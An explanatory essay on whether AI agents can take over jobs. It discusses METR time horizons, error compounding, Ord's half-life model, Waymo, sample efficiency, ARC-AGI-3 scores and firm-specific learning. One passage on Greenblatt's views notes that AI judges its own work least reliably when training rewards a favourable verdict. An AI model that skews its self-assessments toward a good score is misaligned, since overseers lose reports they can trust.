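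More human comparisons would make the scores easier to interpret. Nobody could reach a normalised gain of 100% in the database task, because that would require answering every question correctly without any exploratory queries, including the first question about an unfamiliar database. A gain of 25% would be close to human performance if experienced analysts gained 35% under the same conditions, but far below it if they gained 80%. Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the tasks.

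A tester can't erase a person's memory between questions, so testing humans requires a different design. Epoch AI compared people's first two playthroughs with their last two, which may exaggerate learning because participants knew the early ones didn't count. A tester could instead give the same late questions to people who had worked through the earlier ones and to equally skilled newcomers. The difference between the two groups would be closely comparable to an agent's gain from experience.

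Testing the claim about jobs would also require a much longer comparison. The text games allow at most ten attempts, and each series of research tasks takes a few hours. None of the experiments followed an agent and a new employee through six months of the same job, with the vague instructions and delayed feedback such jobs involve.

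## Reliability on long tasks as the missing ability

An AI agent that never learned anything new could still take over a job it already knew how to do, if it could finish the work without a serious mistake. Preparing a small firm's tax return, Patel's example, is hard mainly because there are so many chances to make such a mistake during a week of collecting receipts and chasing invoices.

*Reliability* is the chance that an agent completes a whole task when every part of it is within the agent's ability. Repeating the same task helps separate reliability from skill. An agent that fails every time probably lacks a skill the task needs, while an agent that sometimes succeeds has the skill but doesn't apply it consistently. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours,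 OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results clearly show unreliability. Reliability also differs from learning, since a pocket calculator is almost perfectly reliable but doesn't get better with repeated attempts.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task correctly is *p*ⁿ, which is Kremer's product with the same quality at every step.

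| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden improvement in finished work. If an agent fails at 5% of steps and developers halve that rate every few months, the share of hundred-step tasks it finishes goes from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and then 86%, while its success rate on a single step rises only from 95% to 99.8%.

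The error rate has to halve about four and a half times for the share of tasks finished to rise from 10% to 90%, whatever the length of the task. For tasks ten times as long, the same rise comes about 3.3 halvings later. The change would be fairly abrupt in a firm whose tasks are all about the same length, but spread out over time in an economy with tasks of many lengths.

### METR's time horizon

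Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

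Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that August. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a forecaster who had expected slower progress. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending, but the slowdown had not appeared by November.

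The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long horizons are especially uncertain because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take people. With the task suite it used until the autumn, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

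A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

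METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they come with full instructions and a program can score the result. The people who attempt them are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This suggests a lack of judgment, because occasional slips in otherwise competent work can't easily explain the result.

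### Ord's half-life

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so employers need to know how much shorter the horizon becomes when they demand more. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

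*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is *T* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the formula gives these results:

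| Required success | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task | Wait until this horizon reaches 40 hours, if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 13 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 6 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 35 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 3.5 minutes | 34 months |

In Ord's model, each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length of the tasks an AI can complete by ten. At the old doubling time of seven months, Ord estimated that AI would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. An AI that completes week-long tasks half the time would still be unable to complete hour-long tasks 99% of the time.

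The figures for 80% reliability already suggested that time horizons might drop more steeply than Ord's formula predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original paper, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula gives a factor of about three. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's report as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), while the formula predicts 44 minutes.

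Later analyses fitted a curve in which the failure rate can change as the task goes on:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

Here *s* sets the scale. If *κ* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *κ* is below 1, it falls during the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews this work. The analyst Hamilton put *κ* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord himself concluded in 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, and that the rate falls as they work.

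If the failure rate falls during a task, an agent that survives the early part becomes less likely to fail, but failures are relatively common on short tasks. With Hamilton's values for leading models, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of 2 to 22 minutes, compared with Ord's 35 minutes. All of these figures are extrapolations. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

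Zhao shows that we can't tell from these curves whether the failure rate really falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 5% chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 50% chance. In the first hour, 27.5% of attempts fail. The surviving attempts are mostly at the easier tasks, so about 20% of the attempts still running fail in the second hour, and about 15% in the third. The average failure rate falls even though the rate for each task stays the same. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data suggest that it matters. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses used repeated attempts to correct for differences between tasks, and its estimates imply that the failure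 rate rises during a task.

That correction assumes that the early steps of a long task are as easy as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, received 100 chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. In 800 attempts at each version, it got those first 24 steps right 697 times in the short version and 573 times in the long one. A second model showed an even larger drop. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The share of 48-step attempts completed without an error was also about 50 percentage points below what a constant failure rate would predict.

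For these models, then, a long task was harder than several short ones combined. The models worked without tools or any outside check on their answers, so the result may not apply to an agent that can test its work as it goes.

### Catching and repairing errors

The *p*ⁿ formula treats every mistake as fatal, but people make mistakes all day and fix most of them. Suppose an agent makes an error at a fraction *e* of steps and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do any damage. Its chance of finishing becomes

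(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

An agent that makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of them finishes 37% of hundred-step tasks. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it finishes 90%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors. Developers can therefore get an agent to complete longer tasks without improving its skill at any single step, and if agents rapidly got better at repairing errors, the amount of work they finish could rise rapidly too.

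Agents were already getting better at recovering from mistakes in METR's early data. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a newer model. They found that newer models adapted much better to mistakes, while the old one repeated actions that had not worked. Recovery may also explain why human performance falls more slowly as tasks get longer. People succeeded at about half of METR's 90-minute tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, though he noted that mixing results from people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

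An agent can repair only the errors it notices. It can tell that something is wrong when a program crashes, but a tax return with a missing invoice looks finished. An agent that misunderstood the assignment will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information themselves. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, are also impossible to undo.

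Another remedy is to retry the whole task. Three independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, give a 75% chance that at least one succeeds, though this helps only if someone can tell which one did. But if the agent always fails at certain tasks, as GPT-5 did, its attempts are far from independent, and retrying those tasks doesn't help.

### How reliable AI has to be for different jobs

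In the threshold model, a sudden jump in automation requires jobs to need similar levels of the missing ability. With reliability, unusually, we can convert the gap between two levels into years of progress. Ord mentions 80%, 99% and 99.9999% as success rates that useful work might require. These are illustrations rather than measurements of particular jobs, but they show how wide the range could be. Under his model, raising the success rate on a task of fixed length from 80% to 99% takes about 4.5 doublings of the time horizon, or 16 months at the current pace. Raising it from 80% to 99.9999% takes nearly 18 doublings, or more than five years.

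If most office jobs required between 95% and 99% reliability, only 2.4 doublings would separate the least demanding job from the most demanding, and AI could pass all of them in about eight months. That would also require the jobs to involve tasks of similar length, because an hour-long task and a week-long one are another 5.3 doublings apart.

The same AI also has very different horizons in different kinds of work. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. The 46% success rate points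 to a horizon far shorter than the week-long one on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that a long horizon on clean tasks overstates reliability in actual jobs. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for employees when tested on Epoch's own work.

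Human checking lowers the reliability that AI needs. Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of ten-hour tasks, and a reviewer who spends an hour on each catches 95% of the failures and redoes them. The firm then delivers good work 99% of the time. The reviewer spends an average of 2.9 hours per task instead of ten, with one hour for checking and 1.9 for redoing failed work. Under Ord's model, the firm can start using the AI about 16 months earlier than if it waited for the AI to reach 99% reliability without review.

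Checking an AI's work saves little effort when it means redoing the work. Checking therefore lets easily checked work be automated earlier but does little to speed up the automation of other work, which spreads the reliability thresholds for different kinds of work further apart. It also makes the decline in employment more gradual, as combining the leftover tasks of several jobs does.

### Self-driving cars

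Driving is the best-known job in which a lack of reliability has held back automation. A car that drives well on most trips still needs a driver if nobody can predict which trip will go wrong. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded place by place.

In September 2026, Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026) lists estimated fleets of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in each of the three new cities. Waymo also admits passengers in stages within each city. It opened San Antonio,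 San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app on 14 October, after a period of more limited access (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses figures from California, which publishes the most detailed data. From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state and had 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. The count includes any contact, however minor, so it is not directly comparable with the crashes that human drivers report to the police. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about four times per hundred rides. The company could remove the driver well before the car could handle every situation alone, because remote staff could deal with the exceptions.

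Waymo's latest improvement in safety didn't bring a jump in use. Its collision rate fell by about 40% from the previous quarter, while the number of rides fell by 3%. Ridership reached a record of about 357,000 rides a week in September, but that was only 8% above the peak in April. Part of the reason is that driving involves several tasks with different thresholds. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, and ridership recovered after it began returning to them at the end of July.

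Reliability was also only one condition for expansion. In August, California's regulator approved service across a much larger area (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo announces big CA service expansion*, 2026), but Waymo said it would introduce the service there gradually. Expansion can still be quick once several conditions are met. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to Fred Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). That is about a sixth of the total area listed in September.

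Reliable software agents could spread through offices faster than self-driving cars spread through cities. Each new city needs vehicles, depots and often a permit, whereas a firm could start thousands of copies of an agent as soon as it had the computing power. Office tasks do, however, differ in how much reliability they require, much as quiet streets and freeways do. An agent may be dependable enough to sort invoices long before anyone lets it pay them.

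## Learning from few examples as the missing ability

In many jobs, workers get few chances to learn each part of the work. The owner of the building firm might correct the accounts clerk five times a week, usually about something different each time. How well a worker can learn the job from so few corrections depends on sample efficiency, which is how much the worker learns from each one.

A good employee has both sample efficiency and continual learning, but an AI could have one without the other. Suppose one AI clerk remembers every correction but needs a thousand of them to learn that a certain supplier sends every invoice twice. At five corrections a week, all about this supplier, that would take almost four years. Another AI clerk learns it from one correction but forgets it by the next morning, so the owner has to repeat the correction every working day. A notes file might be enough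 to fix the second clerk's problem, but it wouldn't help the first, which already remembers every correction.

### The macrophage example

Patel makes his clearest case for sample efficiency in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). At a dinner, a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and a model would be easy to train. Patel argues that this misses why employers value people. In his view, it isn't worth building a custom training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, then another for the lab's next small task, and so on.

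To compare the costs using invented numbers, suppose a technician who earns $40 an hour spends 20 minutes a week on this task, a biologist who earns $100 an hour can label one cell every ten seconds, and the lab changes its slide preparation every six months. Automating the task would then save about nine hours of the technician's work, worth about $350, before someone had to teach the AI again.

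| | Custom training | AI that learns like a new technician |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 2,000, costing $560 | 20, costing $6 |
| Biologist's explanation | none | 15 minutes, costing $25 |
| Engineer's time at $100 an hour | 16 hours, costing $1,600 | none |
| Saving over six months | $350 | $350 |
| Net result | loss of $1,810 | gain of about $320 |

Most of the cost of custom training is paying the engineer. But even if a coding agent built the pipeline for free, the labels would cost more than the task is worth. The lab would come out ahead only if the model needed fewer than about 1,250 examples.

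The result is very different for a task that takes 20 hours a week. Automating it would save nearly $21,000 in six months, almost ten times the cost of custom training. As AI learns from fewer examples, tasks should therefore become worth automating roughly in order of size, largest first, which favours gradual automation. Whole jobs may follow a different pattern. Patel points out that workers do a hundred things a day that need judgment and local knowledge, and that these change from one day to the next. If most jobs include tasks that come up only once or twice, an AI has to learn from one or two explanations before it can take over any of those jobs. Many jobs would then become possible to automate at about the same point, when AI nears the human level of sample efficiency.

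### The size of the gap

Patel's million-fold gap is between the amount a model reads in training and the amount a person hears and reads while growing up. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* adds that teaching a model each new skill after this initial training is still expensive. AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook exercise once or twice.

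One objection is that people start with the results of billions of years of evolution. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Evolution may have found good rules for learning, but the genome is too small to store the equivalent of a trained network's weights. Another objection is that children also learn from sight and sound, which would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of this data and are just as intelligent.

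Larger models learn more from each example, and the brain has far more connections than current models have weights, so perhaps size explains the gap. Researchers have fitted formulas to the results of many training runs that allow a rough check:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

The loss measures the model's prediction error, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other letters are constants. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which Patel uses, *α* is about 0.34 and *β* about 0.28. When a developer divides computation optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term 1.82 times as large. It would therefore need about one-eighth as much data (1.82^(1/0.28)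 ≈ 8.5). Patel rounds this to a factor of ten, which is tiny compared with the gap he wants to explain.

The formula describes how models learn by changing their weights. In-context learning is much faster, and people who think the gap is closing mostly point to progress there.

### Greenblatt's reply

In his reply to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Greenblatt attributed the gap between AI and people to two differences of degree, in how well they judge their own work and how much they learn from each attempt. AI judges its own work least reliably when training rewards it for getting a good verdict. People learn more from each attempt partly because they work out why it succeeded or failed.

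The two weaknesses make each other worse. If the owner comments on two of the clerk's hundred tasks in a week, a clerk who can judge the other 98 gets fifty times as much feedback. An AI that judges those tasks badly will learn the wrong lessons from them, and even accurate judgments will help little if it learns little from each one.

In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt says that leading models can understand a large code base in an hour about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks. Their understanding then levels off, well short of someone with two years' experience. He thinks models from about two years earlier could match only about a day of human familiarity. Greenblatt expects developers to extend this progress by training models in a huge variety of situations where they have to learn what they need as they go. A model could then become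 a good engineer at the chipmaker TSMC without any training on TSMC's work.

Patel doubts that the skill would transfer so far. He says the very smart people he knows are not very effective in fields they don't understand, and that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt replies that a quick learner with time to practise and talk to people would do fairly well, because most fields are shallow. They agree that the answer depends on how well learning in environments where results can be checked carries over to work like diplomacy or running a company.

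### What human-level efficiency would imply

Greenblatt also argues that if AI learned as efficiently as people do, it would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman systems. He estimates that the brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and in 2025 he expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. A run of that size could hold about 3,300 lifetimes of learning if the AI learned as much as a person from each example and used no more computation to do so.

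Developers already have much of this computing power. In the 2026 interview, Greenblatt estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took the same 3 × 10²³ operations, and that training Anthropic's Mythos took a little over a thousand times as many. Developers would also have enough text. At Patel's figure of 200 million tokens per person, 3,300 lifetimes would take 660 billion tokens, a small fraction of what leading models are now trained on.

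Greenblatt acknowledges that the conclusion depends on how much computation the AI needs per example. He says that either AI will remain less sample-efficient than people, or matching them will take more computation per example. For instance, a learner might have to rehearse every experience in thousands of imagined variations.

| Computation per example, compared with the brain | Lifetimes of learning in a run of 10²⁷ operations |
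|---|---|
| The same | 3,300 |
| 100 times as much | 33 |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.3 |

In the bottom row, an AI that learned from as few examples as a person does still could not get through one lifetime of learning. The figure for the brain is uncertain too. It corresponds to about ten years at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if the true speed were 10¹⁷, the top row would fall to 33 lifetimes.

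Even an AI that learns inefficiently could take over many jobs, since it would need to learn only the local details of each one. Greenblatt's argument about superhuman systems therefore requires much more efficient learning than the argument about jobs does. But he expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best humans.

### Collecting data for every job

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how much weak sample efficiency would slow an AI that was improving itself. Forethought would be surprised if a shortage of data made this process take more than twice as long. The estimate is a judgment rather than the result of a model, and it covers only the period after AI matches people at AI research. Forethought thinks data shortages might significantly delay AI reaching that level.

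Part of the slowdown comes from what Forethought calls a *paradigm tax*. Current models understand today's AI methods because people have written millions of articles and programs that use them. If AI invented a new method, a few papers about it would not be enough to teach the next model, so developers would have to generate many varied examples. Good data would also be harder to find once AI surpassed human experts, because it could no longer learn by copying them.

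Forethought argues that such costs would slow every step by a similar proportion and so would not stop progress from speeding up. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each step is still half as long as the one before.

The paper then turns to ordinary jobs. It assumes that AI research has by this point produced methods that need no more examples than people do to learn something. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

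This argument depends on how efficiently the AI is assumed to learn. If it needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, the 300 years would be equal to about four months on the job. Recordings from other workplaces also help less with local knowledge. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because AI would have to learn them by following the one person who has them, like an apprentice. In the biologist's case, slides from a thousand other labs could show an AI what macrophages usually look like, but not how they look after this lab's preparation.

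### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

Unfamiliar games allow a fairly direct comparison of how much experience people and AI need. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, a player enters a two-dimensional puzzle game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. It first used the second-best person as the baseline but found that this rewarded luck, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level. This median excludes everyone who failed, so it is somewhat better than typical performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would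 score 48% on the public games.

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. In the standard test setup, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and July's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, while GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. With OpenAI's own software for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Several smaller models from the same autumn still scored below 6%.

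Some of the earlier failures were due to forgetting. The standard setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model itself hadn't changed, so its lower score had been due more to forgetting than to slow learning. Memory mattered even more for Astra. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on its effort setting, but when its reasoning was kept, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no reasoning effort.

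*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found similarly fast learning in weaker models. It compared eight open models with 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The models received the games as text, with objects identified only by colour, and some general hints about such games. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest match to people, needed about as many steps as they did to win a level for the first time. Conventional game-playing programs, which learn by changing their weights, needed orders of magnitude more.

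People made better use of what they had discovered. After first winning a level, they needed a median of 32 steps to win again, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models replayed their first winning route even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. People solved 75% of levels and the best model solved 65%, though the models had a step limit and people had a time limit.

How much a player learns from each attempt also depends on what it chooses to try. In one of Li and colleagues' text games, the player has to work out a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts or refuses. Kimi K3 used each response to decide which property of the food to test next, while GPT-5 Mini did not use the responses in one run. Weaker models sometimes changed several things at once, which made it hard to tell what had caused the result.

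In strategy games, players who have worked out the rules still have to learn to play well. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied this in games such as a small version of Othello, where beginners like to flip as many discs as possible. This looks like progress but often leaves them with fewer good moves later. Over repeated games, people shifted fairly steadily towards moves that were better in the long run. AI agents that kept lessons from earlier games often improved only briefly and erratically.

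Most jobs also give slower and less certain feedback than these games. ARC-AGI-3 responds to every action under fixed rules, whereas the biologist who labels a dot on a slide as a macrophage gets no response from the slide to show whether she was right. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have almost perfect scores on the benchmark, yet neither met Epoch AI's standard for employees on Epoch's own work. Learning game rules quickly is therefore not enough to make an AI a drop-in remote worker. A closer test of the biologist's job would give a current model and a new technician the same twenty labelled cells from her lab, then compare their accuracy on the next thousand.

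## Whether jobs need the missing ability or can be automated without it

After ten years at one firm, a bookkeeper knows many things about it that an equally qualified new hire does not. If her work depends on this local knowledge, an AI that can't learn on the job will struggle to replace her. But it could still take over jobs where local knowledge is only a small advantage, or where developers can teach it the important parts in advance.

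### What workers learn from a particular job

Labour economists estimate the value of local knowledge by comparing workers who have similar total experience but have spent different lengths of time with their current employer. If a bookkeeper who has spent ten years at one firm earns more than a similar bookkeeper who has spent ten years across five, part of the difference probably reflects what the first has learned about her firm. Topel (1991), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, estimated that ten years with the same employer raised a typical American man's pay by over 25%, and that he would lose this gain if the job ended.

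Some of what looks like knowledge of a firm may really be knowledge of an occupation. In *Occupational Specificity of Human Capital*, Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) found that five years in an occupation went with 12% to 20% higher pay, and that time with a particular employer mattered relatively little once they took this into account. The distinction matters for AI because a developer can teach a model the knowledge that bookkeepers everywhere share just once, while habits differ from firm to firm.

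Pay probably understates local knowledge, because an employer doesn't have to pay much for a skill that no other firm wants. In *Tenure and Output*, Shaw and Lazear (2008) therefore measured the output of workers who replaced car windscreens. Output rose steeply over a worker's first eight months, but pay rose much less. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. A surgeon's patients were more likely to survive at a hospital where the surgeon had recently done more operations. Extra practice at other hospitals made no clear difference. So even in a profession with long, standardised training, part of a surgeon's skill seems to depend on familiar colleagues and equipment.

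Occupations also differ in what their workers learn. In *Empirical Evidence on Occupation and Industry Specific Human Capital*, Sullivan (2010) found that craft workers earned 14% more after five years in their occupation but gained nothing from experience in a particular industry. Managers earned 23% more after five years in an industry. Continual learning might therefore be useful in both jobs but be a different ability in each, since craft workers apparently learn their trade and managers learn their industry.

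None of these figures shows that jobs can't be automated without local learning. New employees usually do some useful work before they know the firm, and an AI that never learned would be like a new employee every day. If newcomers produced 70% as much as experienced colleagues, many employers would accept that output from an AI at a tenth of the salary.

Firms would not accept a permanent newcomer where the mistakes cost more than the work is worth. Suppose a new clerk does $200 worth of work a day but wrongly pays a $5,000 bill every ten days. The mistakes cost an average of $500 a day, so the firm loses $300 a day. It might tolerate this for a few weeks from a person who was going to improve, but not from a system that wasn't. Firms' current hiring shows which jobs they will give to permanent newcomers. They hire temporary staff to enter data and freelancers to design a logo, but they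 rarely bring in a new person every week to run the accounts.

Experience seems to have been essential in a recent case at Ford. *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company took back about 300 veteran engineers after AI tools failed to fix its quality problems. Ford then came top of an industry survey of new-car quality for the first time in years. A Ford vice president said the tools lacked the training to replace these engineers. This could mean that the tools needed to learn on the job as the veterans had, or only that nobody had taught them what the veterans knew. In the second case, Ford could train the tools on that knowledge without needing them to learn on the job.

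### The big world argument

Javed and Sutton (2024) give a general reason to doubt workarounds for continual learning in *The Big World Hypothesis and Its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence*. They hypothesize that in many learning problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't observe everything that matters or store the best action for every situation. It should therefore use its limited capacity for the part of the world it is in now, and keep changing as it moves on. They expect this to remain true as computers improve, partly because the world contains other agents, which also become more complex.

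Continuing to learn can help even when the world follows fixed rules. For example, imagine an agent that predicts how many days customers will take to pay their bills but can store only one number. It sees 100 bills from a customer who pays after 10 days, then 100 from one who pays after 50, and keeps alternating between them. If the stored number is fixed, the average error is at least 20 days. If the agent replaces the number with the latest result, it is wrong only when the customer changes. That produces a 40-day error once every 100 bills, for an average error of 0.4 days.

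If the agent could store two numbers and tell the customers apart, it could learn both payment times in advance and make no errors. The hope behind large models is essentially the same, that they can store so much that they have less need to adapt. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Sutton called the idea that a model could learn everything beforehand a dream, because every workplace has its own people with their own preferences. Extra capacity doesn't help with facts that didn't exist during training, such as a new client's request.

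The argument gives convincing evidence that nearly every job requires some adaptation, but much less evidence about how much a job requires or whether the AI's weights have to change. The agent in the example would do just as well if it wrote the latest payment time in a notes file. An AI can also handle many new situations with general skill. Every robotaxi trip differs in some way from the trips in the car's training data, yet Waymo's cars complete the great majority of them without remote help. Nearly all jobs therefore share the need to adapt, but that need is often small, and only the jobs where it is large support the gating argument.

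### Teaching skills before the job starts

Developers teach AI specific job skills mainly through *practice environments*. An environment for bookkeeping might contain a copy of an accounting program, several hundred invented invoices, and a checker that tests whether the AI paid the right ones. The AI attempts the task many times, the checker scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

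In a common training method, the developer compares the score of each attempt with the average score for the same task. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then reinforces the two successes with a weight of 0.75 and discourages the six failures with a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The environment therefore has to include tasks that the model can already do occasionally.

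Long office tasks are hard to practise this way. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pointed out that an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. It would also have to process many images of the screen, and developers had no large collection of recorded computer use to start from. Models might help by building millions of practice programs for themselves, though Patel doubted this would be easy.

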